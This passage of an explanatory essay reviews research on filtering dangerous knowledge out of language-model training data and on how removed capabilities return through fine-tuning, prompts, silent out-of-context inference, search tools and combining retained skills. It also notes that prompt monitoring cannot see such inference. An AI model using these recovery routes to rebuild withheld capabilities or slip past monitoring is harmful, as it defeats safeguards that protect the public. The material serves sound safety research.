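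One proposed explanation is that the difference depends on what the filter removes. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, and a model that has seen none of them will struggle to produce it. Rudeness or willingness to help with a bad request requires no particular fact, so a model can learn it from almost any text. This is a hypothesis based on small models. If it is right, restricting a model's knowledge in advance suits building blocks that are facts, but may suit widely used skills poorly.

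### Anthropic's experiment and the 33 per cent

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The forget domain was harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers first compared six ways of recognising this information, from simple name matching to a large language model with written instructions.

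Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they tested five of these methods on harmful and harmless samples written by a language model. They used the F1 score, which accounts for both missed documents and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The large model with instructions scored 0.96, and a much smaller model trained on examples scored 0.94. Running the large model on the whole training collection would have taken too much computing power, so they also tried using the small model first and the large one as a second check.

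The two-step filter failed. Its second step had ranked first in the comparison, but models trained on the filter's output scored slightly higher on the harmful-knowledge test than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the artificial samples, and they settled on the small model alone. Accuracy on test documents is evidently a poor guide to how well a filter works, and the only reliable check is to train a model on the filtered data, which is expensive.

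To do this, they trained pairs of models from scratch, one with the filter and one without, on equal numbers of documents. The harmful-knowledge test used multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark. Accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. Chen and colleagues call this a 33 per cent reduction because they measure it from the 25 per cent that a model would get by guessing. The unfiltered model was 8.7 points above that level and the filtered model 5.8 points above it:

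(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 0.33

Subtracting the chance score is sensible, since a model that knows nothing still scores 25 per cent by guessing. But it also makes a small absolute change look large when the unfiltered model knows little. Chen and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.4 points for each accuracy. If these uncertainties are independent standard errors, the true reduction could easily be from about 27 to 39 per cent.

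Applying the same formula to the results of O'Brien and colleagues makes them easier to compare with Anthropic's. Their weak filter removed 42 per cent of the lead over guessing on the full WMDP-Bio test, 50 per cent on the screened questions and 84 per cent on the cloze questions. The size of the reduction therefore depends heavily on the form of the test, even for a single pair of models. Differences in the filters, subjects and models may also explain part of the gap from Anthropic's result, so the figures cannot be used to tell which method works better.

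At the threshold that gave the 33 per cent reduction, Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary chemistry and biology. They describe the model only as medium-sized and do not report how much text the filter removed. They did not test how much of the lost knowledge fine-tuning or prompting could restore, and left that to later work. The experiment is therefore evidence that filtering can lower a test score without significant loss in other areas, but it did not measure how hard the lost knowledge would be to recover.

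### Filtering words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents can't remove part of one. If a travel article about a seaside town contains a single sentence on when the tide turns, the filter has to keep or remove the entire article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead.

Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the forget domain because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. The retain domain included biology, which is close enough to medicine for an imprecise filter to damage it. Filtering whole documents suits this training data poorly, because only about 23 per cent of the documents contained no medical tokens. For comparison, they also built a document classifier, which marked 18 per cent of documents as medical. Only half of the tokens in those documents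 were medical, so removing the documents would discard as much non-medical text as medical text and still miss the medical passages in other documents.

A token filter can work by *masking* or by *removal*. Suppose the filter marks "high water" in the sentence "Wait for high water before you leave". Under masking, the model reads the whole sentence but is not trained to predict those two words. Removal also replaces them with a blank marker, so the model reads only "Wait for … before you leave". Masking keeps the text coherent, but the model may still learn something about the marked words from their surroundings. Removal prevents this but leaves broken sentences.

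Either method needs a label for every token, and nobody could label billions of tokens by hand. Rathi and Radford obtained the first labels from a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. One language model described each feature, and another picked out the medical ones. Discarding features with unreliable descriptions left 600. A token counts as medical if it activates at least two of these far more strongly than usual. The label then spreads to neighbouring tokens that activate at least one, so that it covers the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

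This procedure is too slow for a whole training collection, so Rathi and Radford used it on a sample and trained a much smaller classifier to predict the resulting labels. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word such as "virus" may refer to an illness or a computer program. It reached an F1 score of 0.89 on web text.

They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability. The largest models trained with either kind of filtering scored near chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no visible effect on subjects further from medicine. On users' health questions that called for a written answer, token filtering cut correctness by a factor of ten or more, as graded by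 a language model. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with removal described a cold as a lack of heat.

### What the 7,000-fold slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford report a "7000× compute slowdown" in medicine for the largest model trained with token removal. They measured the filtered model's loss on medical articles, which is how badly it predicts their text. They then estimated that an unfiltered model could reach the same loss with about one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train the filtered model.

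The ratio for document filtering was about 30. Both ratios grew with model size. Larger models improve at predicting every kind of text, but the filtered models improved more slowly on medical text than the unfiltered ones, so they fell further behind.

The ratio of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the trend of the unfiltered models to models smaller than any in Rathi and Radford's series. They describe the series as spanning two orders of magnitude in computation, while a factor of 7,000 is nearly four. A ratio in the thousands is plausible, but the exact figure is less certain than the ordering of the methods.

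The slowdown compares two ways of training from scratch, so it doesn't measure how much work an attacker who already has the filtered model would need to restore what was removed. Rathi and Radford tested this separately by fine-tuning models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered baseline. They compared the results with those for RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of the subject to be forgotten. At 1.8 billion parameters, restoring a model trained with token removal took 13 times as many tokens as restoring one treated with RMU. Models trained with masking took 3 times as many, and those trained with document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

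These numbers are much smaller than 7,000, and the last is hard to reconcile with the more than tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues report for document filtering over circuit breaking. The experiments differ in subject, model size, unlearning method and measure of success, any of which could explain the discrepancy. One plausible reason is that medicine is scattered across ordinary web pages, so a document filter misses much more of it than it would of a narrow technical subject. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their original training, whichever method was used, though that proportion fell more slowly for filtering than for RMU.

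### Errors, timing and refusals

Because labels are never perfect, Rathi and Radford tested how errors affect filtering by flipping some labels at random. Even a few extra errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold to remove more text. This worked in larger models, which could still learn the retain domain from the remaining text, but it somewhat lowered performance on everything.

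Filtering was about ten times less effective when the researchers began it only after 40 per cent of the training, so a developer can't save money by filtering only the data for the last stage. But the finding also suggests that a company could train one filtered model and add the missing subject at the end for approved customers, without paying for a second full training run.

A model trained on filtered data might know too little about a subject to recognise questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to decline health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained with document filtering refused both kinds at similar rates. Rathi and Radford think token filtering makes the task easy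 because the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Within the missing subject, however, their filtered models were worse at telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to answer questions on one and refuse the other.

### From single questions to whole tasks

All three experiments compare models that differ mainly in their training data, so the filtering very probably caused the differences in their scores. Each also found that an automatic filter can remove much of a subject with little measurable effect on unrelated ones. But the tests cover one piece of knowledge at a time or measure how well a model predicts text. None of the experiments gives a model a dangerous task with many steps or uses a model at the scale of the leading commercial systems. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that real misuse may require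 reasoning about images and using tools, which WMDP-Bio does not test. They did not train their models to act as chatbots or agents.

This is the main gap in the evidence on dangerous combinations, and it could make filtering look either more or less effective than it is. Suppose a task needs five facts, and filtering lowers the chance that a model knows each one from 90 to 70 per cent. If the facts are independent, the chance that it knows all five falls from 59 per cent (0.9<sup>5</sup>) to 17 per cent (0.7<sup>5</sup>). A modest drop on single questions could therefore mean a large drop on whole tasks. But this assumes that the model can't infer a missing fact or look it up.

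Larger models could also need less text to learn a subject. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses, or from a handful of examples in its prompt.

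## Inferring or looking up a missing piece

A filter can remove every document that states a fact and still leave evidence for it. Suppose a developer deletes every mention of how far a boat's keel extends below the waterline, but keeps thousands of log entries that record the depth of the water and whether the boat touched bottom. If the boat floated in 2.0 metres of water and grounded in 1.8, its keel must extend between 1.8 and 2.0 metres below the waterline. Anyone who compared enough entries could narrow that range.

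A language model might make this comparison during training. *Out-of-context reasoning* means drawing a conclusion from facts spread over the training data, with none of them in the prompt. Evans (2026) explains in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* that the model doesn't write out this reasoning, which happens inside the network as the model answers or gradually during training. A company that screens prompts and written intermediate steps would therefore see no trace of the inference before the answer appeared.

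### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could recover a censored fact in this way. They call the ability *inductive* out-of-context reasoning because the model has to pool many observations. In one of their five tasks, they labelled Paris "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of how far City 50337 was from known cities, such as 16,900 kilometres from Sydney.

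A single distance places the hidden city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance usually leaves two possible points, and a third shows which is correct. The researchers added random errors to the distances so that the model could not simply match a figure it had memorised. They also used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden one, so that a nearby city could not reveal the location. The examples also gave compass directions.

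Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, varying the labels, the wording and the order of the training examples. Each copy had to learn five hidden cities at once: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. It trained on 25,225 examples, 5,045 per city, none of which mentioned a hidden city's name, country or food.

When the researchers then asked which city a label stood for, the models named it correctly 56 per cent of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. The models also assigned an average probability of 57 per cent to the right local food when the wrong choices came from neighbouring countries. To check that the models weren't just favouring one answer, such as "Paris", for every label, the researchers measured how likely the same answers were when they asked about a different label. The right answers were consistently more likely with the correct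 label.

Treutlein and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised the examples and worked out the city only when asked. They put up to 200 examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model they had not fine-tuned, again without letting it write out its reasoning. It essentially failed to identify the cities. They concluded that the fine-tuned models had probably made the inference during training.

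### Coins, formulas and the limits of the result

The other four tasks don't depend on geography. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5.

| Task | What the training examples show | What the model must infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single flips of a labelled coin | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but the probabilities the models gave were enough to tell a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 for 22 of 24 models |
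| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 labelled formulas | Each formula | Usable definitions for most simple formulas, worse for more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs of two formulas, without labels | Which two formulas | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of labelled zeros and ones are odd or even | The value behind each label | 80 per cent average probability on the right value |

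GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both models. The researchers left out the functions task because fine-tuning GPT-4 on it would have cost too much. On the city task, GPT-4 also learned the training task better, predicting distances with an average error of about 180 kilometres, compared with 280 for GPT-3.5. On the other three, it learned the training task no better than GPT-3.5 but was still better at stating the hidden fact. This suggests that the ability to infer grows with scale, but the comparison involves only two models, and Treutlein and colleagues point out that the models may differ in architecture and fine-tuning method.

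The results also varied a lot between training runs and depended on the wording of the questions. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way, because that would require much more complex reasoning. Their experiment is best read as a first demonstration that this kind of inference is possible.

### Does the model learn anything new?

GPT-3.5 had already learned a lot about Paris before fine-tuning, including its name, country and food. During fine-tuning, it learned that an unfamiliar label referred to Paris. If a developer had filtered information about Paris out of the pretraining data, the model would have had much less to connect the label to.

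*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on a newer model, supports this reading. The researchers repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, using a common form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. The model almost never inferred the hidden city or formula when every layer had additions, but with an addition in one well-chosen layer, it did well on one formula, 3x + 2, and had some success with cities. The researchers suspect that training every layer fitted the model too closely to the training examples.

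They then found that the single-layer training pushed the model's internal activity in nearly the same direction whatever the text was, even in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Researchers call such a fixed push a *steering vector*. Wang, Engels and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly and added them only where the label appeared, and the model again identified the hidden city or formula. They hypothesize that the model already represents the concept and that training finds a push towards it.

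They call the hypothesis "fuzzy", and they did not test a model that lacked the concept. One such test would be to remove every mention of Paris from the pretraining data and then fine-tune the model on the distances. The model might learn where the hidden city is without being able to say anything else about it.

The coin and function tasks go somewhat further than the city task because GPT-3.5 learned facts that were not in its original training data, namely the bias of a particular coin and the link between a random label and the formula x + 883. But GPT-3.5 could already work with probabilities and addition. This evidence suggests that filtering is more likely to fail if it removes one number from a subject the model can otherwise handle than if it removes the subject's central ideas.

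### Two facts instead of thousands of hints

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found that models inferred almost nothing in a test that looks easier. They invented people with names such as XenoGlimmer and gave them random birth years between 1991 and 2010. They might teach a model that one person was born in 2010 and a second was born in the same year, then ask for the second person's birth year. Before testing, they fine-tuned each model until it correctly answered more than 90 per cent of questions about the taught facts.

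The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta.

| Taught facts and question | Guessing | Facts learned in training | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two birth years; are they the same? | 50.0 | 50.8 | 100.0 |
| One birth year and a same-year pair; when was the other person born? | 5.0 | 5.0 | 100.0 |
| Two same-year pairs with one person in common; were the other two born in the same year? | 50.0 | 50.5 | 89.3 |

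Harder versions, which involved comparing ages, showed the same pattern. Four other models with 7 to 13 billion parameters also stayed close to chance. Putting the two facts side by side in the training text hardly helped, and training on 10,000 worked examples of the inference raised accuracy by only a few points.

Hu and colleagues then trained the model to write out the relevant facts from memory before answering. This raised its score on the first question to 93.5 per cent but left the other two near chance. The model could recall a person's birth year but not who else was born that year. Its main difficulty was therefore finding the stored facts rather than reasoning about them. These are small, old models, and Evans notes that recent ones are much better than GPT-3 at chaining learned facts.

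Hints can also be divided between the training data and the prompt, as in *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025). Abduction is inference to the most plausible explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn on a dry day and concludes that a sprinkler was on. The researchers trained models on descriptions of three invented chatbots: Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data included no sample replies. The researchers then put sample replies in the prompt, as though the model had written them, and asked the model its name.

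OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "Pangolin" at least 84 per cent of the time after one or more German replies, compared with 49 per cent with none. It did not correctly name the other two chatbots, and the smaller GPT-4o mini named none of the three. In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o in seven steps on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. A model already trained on the chatbot descriptions used as many of these words after four steps as a model without that training did after seven. But it called itself Axolotl less and less often after the second step. One clear success in three is weak evidence, but it shows that a user can sometimes lead a model to a stored fact without naming it.

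### Why the experiments disagree

In the city task, fine-tuning worked better than putting the examples in the prompt, but in the birth-year task the prompt worked far better. The number of hints probably explains much of the difference. Thousands of examples about City 50337 push the weights in a consistent direction during training, even though each one contains little information. But a model that isn't allowed to write anything down has trouble combining 200 noisy distances from the prompt at once. In the birth-year task, the model can easily deduce the answer from two facts in the prompt, but nothing in the training rewards it for connecting them.

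A model is therefore more likely to recover a fact that a developer has removed if it left traces in thousands of the remaining documents than if it follows from two obscure sentences. Recovery also depends on the kind of fact. Treutlein and colleagues hid familiar cities and short formulas, and their models struggled even when the answer was just a pair of unlabelled formulas. Someone rebuilding a missing scientific method would have to infer many connected details.

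In all these experiments, the researchers also fine-tuned models on data they had made for the purpose. In ordinary pretraining, the relevant hints are scattered among a vast number of irrelevant documents. Treutlein and colleagues think this could make inference harder, but that the greater variety of the data could also help.

The filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about pretraining. Their filtered models did barely better than guessing on the cloze questions, so whatever hints the filter missed were not enough for a model of that size to work out the answers without written reasoning. A larger model might infer more from the same hints.

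### Deriving the knowledge from first principles

A more general argument against filtering is that a model could rediscover the missing knowledge by reasoning, even if the data contains no hints of it. People discovered all the dangerous knowledge now in books and papers by starting from what they knew at the time. A filtered model still contains much of that earlier knowledge, and often a great deal of later science, so in principle it only needs to reason as well as the discoverers did.

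The model may even have an easier task than the original discoverers had. A user can describe the result they want without using the missing term, just as someone can ask how to predict when the sea will be high without using the word "tide". The user may also know that a solution exists, which the discoverers did not. News reports and novels can reveal roughly what it looks like. A developer could close this route completely only by removing general science or weakening the model's reasoning, and either would ruin the model for most other purposes.

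The main reply is that deriving something can be far harder than recalling it. Suppose a procedure has five steps, with ten plausible options at each step and only one that works. A model that remembers the procedure needs no trials. A model that has to work it out needs at most 50 if it can check each step separately, but it may need as many as 100,000 (10<sup>5</sup>) if it can test only the complete procedure.

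Those checks often require experiments. Newton's theory of gravity explains why most coasts have two high tides a day, but the height of the tide in a particular harbour also depends on the shape of the coast and the seabed, so port authorities measure it. A model can't deduce the depth of an unsurveyed harbour entrance, however well it reasons. In subjects that depend on laboratory work, a text-only model can suggest experiments, but someone else has to run them. An untrained user may also be unable to tell a correct derivation from a plausible mistake.

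The reply is strongest for measurements and for techniques that people refined through repeated failures. It weakens if an agent can run simulations or operate laboratory equipment, because these provide the missing checks. Even at its strongest, it supports only the claim that filtering makes a dangerous combination harder to obtain, not that filtering prevents it.

A hosted model would normally have to write out a long derivation step by step, so the host can inspect the steps. In this respect, derivation is easier to catch than the silent inference in the city experiment. This advantage disappears when people run an open-weight model on their own computers.

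### Training a model only on old text

The fine-tuning experiments can't establish how far a model could get from first principles, because they all start from models trained on modern text. A more direct test would be to train a model only on text from before a certain date and see whether it can make later discoveries. For example, the training text could stop before 1687, when Newton published his explanation of the tides. Sailors and scholars had already recorded that tides follow the moon, so the model would have much of the evidence but not the theory.

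Every document would need the correct date. A scan of an old book may include a modern introduction, and an editor's footnote may give away the discovery. The examples used to train the base model to answer questions would also have to be free of later ideas, which is difficult if a modern model writes them. Even the questions could leak the answer. For example, asking whether the moon's gravity could raise the sea supplies the main idea.

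A success would be more informative than a failure. If the researchers could rule out leaks, it would show that a model can still make a discovery that was removed from its training data. A failure could mean only that the model was weak, since far less text survives from before 1687 than developers use to train a modern model.

A cut-off date also removes much more than a filter does. The model in this example would lack three centuries of mathematics and physics, while a model filtered for one dangerous subject would keep nearly all of it. If the model failed to rediscover the theory of tides, that would therefore be weak evidence of what a filtered model could derive. A closer comparison would be to remove a single discovery, and everything that depends on it, from modern data and measure how much computation the model needs to find it again.

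### Supplying the piece in the prompt

A model does not have to infer a missing piece if someone can give it that piece. In *UnUnlearning*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) use the term *ununlearning* for using the prompt to teach a model something it has forgotten or never learned. They argue that this undermines any attempt to control a model's behaviour by removing knowledge.

They illustrate the argument with a model that knows six basic animal features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. To stop the model from ever reasoning about tigers, the developer removes the concept perfectly. But the model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, and it still knows what a cat is. A user can therefore define a tiger in one sentence, perhaps under another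 name, and the model can reason about tigers again.

This argument applies to data filtering as much as to unlearning, because Shumailov and colleagues assume *exact* unlearning, which leaves a model equivalent to one that never saw the removed data. No removal method could do better, and the prompt still restores the concept. Under the closure condition, removing "tiger" from K achieves nothing if the user can supply the rule that produces it in the prompt.

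Their paper contains no experiments, but other results support the central point. In the open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues, a filtered model scored close to the unfiltered one when the prompt contained the relevant passage. Scores for the models that Hu and colleagues tested rose from chance to between 85 and 100 per cent when the facts were in the prompt instead of the training data.

The tiger is especially easy to rebuild because the model retained all its parts. If the developer had also removed "tail", one of the basic units in the example, the user could not have rebuilt the tiger from the remaining features. The model would still recognise zebras, but not cats. A prompt can also teach some things better than others. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that a description alone is not always enough for a model to do a task perfectly.

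Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to filter content during use and that the filter must catch attempts to reintroduce removed knowledge. They do not expect filtering to work perfectly, because whether a request is harmful often depends on its context, and a user can split a forbidden request into pieces that look harmless. They also consider training the model to treat some knowledge as off limits, but the developer would have to foresee the harmful uses. A refusal could also help an attacker by confirming that a particular question matters.

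### Search tools and research agents

A user who has to supply the missing piece must know what it is and where to find it. An agent with a search tool can do much of this work. If a calculation requires the depth of a boat's keel, the agent can identify the missing figure, search for the boat's specifications, read several pages and put the figure into the calculation. It can also save what it finds in a file and return to it many steps later.

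Tools can replace skills as well as facts. An agent that is poor at predicting tides can run a program that predicts them. The agent can also check its guesses against the program, which makes a missing piece easier to derive.

Search can still fail if the missing information isn't public. A filtered model may also be worse at telling reliable pages from bad ones because it lacks the relevant background knowledge.

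A calculation with invented numbers shows how much judgement could matter. Suppose a task needs five missing facts, and for each one the agent has an 80 per cent chance of finding a good page and a 90 per cent chance of using it correctly. It gets each fact right 72 per cent of the time and all five right only 19 per cent of the time (0.72<sup>5</sup>). If it recognises its mistakes and tries once more with the same odds, those chances rise to 92 per cent and 66 per cent. Filtering could therefore still hinder an agent with unrestricted search if it made the agent worse at recognising its mistakes.

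### What the model adds to the document

O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find the right passage can also read it, which implies that the model adds little danger. This argument is weaker if the model explains a difficult text or corrects the user's misunderstandings. It is weaker still for agents, because the agent also finds the passage.

Researchers could measure the added danger by giving three groups of people the same harmless but difficult task. One group would have only a search engine, another would also have a filtered model that can search, and the third would have an unfiltered model that can search. The difference in performance between the first two groups would show how much the filtered model adds to search alone. The difference between the two groups with models would show how much protection filtering still gives when search is available.

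Filtering the training data can make it easier to monitor prompts and search results. This weakens the objection that filtering is redundant if a company already has to monitor them and the monitoring works. An unfiltered model can recall a dangerous fact without outside help, so the host may have only the request and the answer to examine. A filtered model usually has to get the fact from a prompt, a web page or a long written derivation, all of which the host can inspect. This helps less if the missing piece is also common in harmless work, because a search for it will then look innocent.

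## Combining pieces that were left in

Nobody has written down most of the combinations that a model's knowledge would allow. A developer might therefore hope that a model can't produce a dangerous combination if no training document describes it, even when the training data covers every part. This would be the least damaging form of advance restriction, because the model would lose almost nothing useful. Whether it can work depends on *compositional generalisation*, which means succeeding on combinations that were absent from the training data but whose parts were present.

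Researchers test whether a model can combine known parts in new ways by training it on all the parts and some of the combinations, then testing it on combinations left out of the training data. A model that succeeds can't have copied the answer from an example. Unlike in tests of inferring unstated facts, the training data contains every part, and only the combination is new.

### Drawing a small blue triangle

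Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) ran this test on diffusion models, a common type of image generator, in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. Each picture showed a circle or a triangle that was red or blue and large or small, which makes eight combinations. The researchers trained a model on four of them: a large red circle and the three combinations that differ from it in one property. The model therefore saw triangles, blue shapes and small shapes, but never two of these properties together. The researchers used a short code to specify what to draw, so the model did not have to interpret a written prompt.

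The model also learned to draw the held-out combinations, though it took longer. It got shapes and sizes roughly right by its fourth pass through the training data, but it drew nearly everything in red, the most common colour, until about the tenth. Around the twentieth pass, it began to use blue in combinations that differed from a training example in one property. It drew the small blue triangle, which differs in two properties, around the fortieth.

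### The product rule

A model gets a small blue triangle right only if it gets the size, colour and shape all right. If it succeeds at each part independently, its chance of getting them all right is the product of the separate chances, as in the earlier calculations with five facts. For five parts, that chance is 0.59 if the model has a 0.9 chance on each part, and 0.03 (0.5<sup>5</sup>) if it has a 0.5 chance on each.

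One weak part can therefore keep the value for the whole low. If four parts are at 0.9 and the fifth is at 0.1, the whole is at 0.07, about a ninth of what it would be with all five at 0.9. In the experiment, colour was the weak part for the small blue triangle. This favours advance restriction, since a developer can make a combination much less likely by weakening only one part.

The rule also means that a combined ability can appear suddenly as models improve in general. If a model succeeds at each part 50 per cent of the time, a developer who tests only the whole task sees a 3 per cent success rate and may conclude that the model can't do it. If the next model succeeds at each part 90 per cent of the time, it completes the whole task 59 per cent of the time, although its success rate on each part has less than doubled. Okawa and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why large models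 sometimes gain abilities abruptly. Testing the parts separately would give earlier warning.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the rule than it may seem, because the researchers built multiplication into their measurement. They trained three classifiers to recognise shape, colour and size, and defined accuracy on a combination as the product of the classifiers' probabilities. With a measure that added the scores instead, the same model seemed to improve smoothly. Multiplying is reasonable here, since a small red triangle is no use to someone who needs a small blue one. But the order in which the combinations appeared, and how late blue appeared, are more informative than the product.

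For other tasks, the product of the parts' success rates can be too low or too high. It can be too low if one weakness, such as trouble reading long prompts, makes all five parts fail together, because parts with success rates of 0.5 could then all succeed half the time. The product can also be too high because it doesn't account for the difficulty of joining the parts.

Okawa and colleagues also use a simple model of how long a combination takes to appear. Suppose that at every training step an AI model has a chance *p* of learning each of *n* parts, and that it never forgets a part it has learned. The chance that it has learned all of them after *t* steps is (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*t*</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at 0.05, the model needs 45 steps to have a 90 per cent chance of knowing a single part, 76 steps for all of five parts and 121 for all of fifty. A combination with many parts is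 therefore only a little safer than one with few, provided that the model keeps learning all of them. But if *p* is zero for even one part, the model never learns the whole combination, however long it trains. This is the simplest argument for removing a part, and it holds only if the model can't infer the part or get it from a prompt.

### How many examples are too many

A data filter always misses something, so it matters how many examples a model needs to learn a part. Okawa and colleagues varied the number of pictures of one combination between 0 and 300. The model learned to change a shape's colour after about ten pictures of a large blue circle, but it learned to change the shape itself only once the number of large red triangles passed a threshold. They conclude that a filter may not have to be perfect if it leaves fewer examples than the threshold.

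This is encouraging for developers who filter data, but the threshold differed between two very simple concepts, and a developer can't know it in advance for a complicated one. A filter could also easily miss ten pictures in a collection of millions. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large commercial models. But when they repeated part of the work on photographs of faces, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the properties, the combinations again appeared in roughly the expected order.

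The choice of combinations in the training data can also matter. When trained on a different set of four combinations, the model learned to associate small size with triangles and drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Fine-tuning it on one of the missing combinations did not fix this, and fine-tuning on others made it lose what it had learned before. So a model can learn every part of a combination and still persistently fail to put them together. In a subject with thousands of concepts, it would be hard to cause such a failure deliberately and harder to be sure it would last.

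### Language models that write out their reasoning

Recent experiments on language models show how much combining the pieces can matter. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses programming tasks. A single-step task might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list 1, 2, 3, counting from zero, which gives 1, 2, 4, 3. In a combined task, the model has to carry the result of each step into the next. It might go on to delete the first item and insert 5 at position 1, which gives 2, 5, 4, 3.

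The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on single steps and another on combined tasks, for the same number of training steps. Training on single steps often improved performance on single steps but did not reliably help with combined tasks. The copy trained on combined tasks improved greatly on those tasks and did about as well on single steps as the copy trained only on single steps. Two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

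The difference grew as the tasks became more complicated. Practice on single steps helped a little when a task only repeated insertions, and little or not at all when it mixed insertions with deletions. In the hardest tasks, a calculation split into branches, and the model later had to combine their results. Every model was almost perfect on the single steps of these tasks, but the copy trained on single steps soon fell to nearly zero on whole tasks as they got longer.

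He and colleagues give two explanations. Errors accumulate, so a model that gets 98 per cent of steps right will complete 20 in a row only 67 per cent of the time (0.98<sup>20</sup>). A half-finished task also puts the model in situations that its single-step examples may not have covered. They found preliminary signs of the same pattern in a pilot study on benchmarks for calling software tools, which would make the pattern relevant to agents.

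An earlier experiment by Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), reported in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, shows the size of the missing factor more clearly. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for instance by reordering it, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". They taught Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to apply the functions by name. They then trained copies of the model in different ways and tested them on nested functions, where the output of one is the input of the next. The tests used functions that were absent from this second round of training.

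| Second round of training | Correct on two nested functions | Correct on three |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The copy trained on single functions applied about 90 per cent of them correctly. By the product rule, it should have solved about 81 per cent of pairs and 73 per cent of triples, but it solved far fewer because it failed to combine the functions. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model made far fewer mistakes in combining functions, and most of its remaining errors came from applying an individual function incorrectly, as the product rule predicts.

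In the result most relevant to dangerous combinations, the ability to combine skills carried over to another task. Yuan and colleagues tested models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Training on pairs of string functions raised accuracy on three-level Countdown problems to 35 per cent, though the model had learned only the basic Countdown skills beforehand and had never trained on combined problems. It needed those basic skills for the training to carry over. If this holds more widely, training a model to combine steps in mathematics may also enable it to combine what it knows about a dangerous subject. Removing one part of a dangerous combination from the training data might prevent this, even though removing every description of the combination itself would not.

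Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning can teach a model about combining skills without earlier examples. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that learned to solve separate algebra problems and then practised chains of three to five problems through reinforcement learning, with each problem using the previous answer. This practice helped only if the earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. That finding is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine skills through reinforcement learning without having seen any combinations beforehand. One possible reason is that their model began with pairs, which it could probably solve occasionally. A model that starts on longer chains and never succeeds gets no reward to learn from.

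Other studies fit the view that a model needs to practise combining skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69 per cent on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning but mostly failed when a problem required two of them together. Yuan and colleagues point out that this training gave the models no reason to learn to combine skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems in pairs, so that a model needs the first answer to solve the second problem. Its results on chains of three suggest that practice with pairs carries over to longer chains.

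Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the structure of a model's solutions to Countdown puzzles. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers than in training and used arrangements of steps it had not seen. It mastered solutions that divide the work evenly before those that require one long chain, and some lopsided arrangements remained difficult. The number of parts is therefore a poor guide to a combination's difficulty, because their arrangement matters too.

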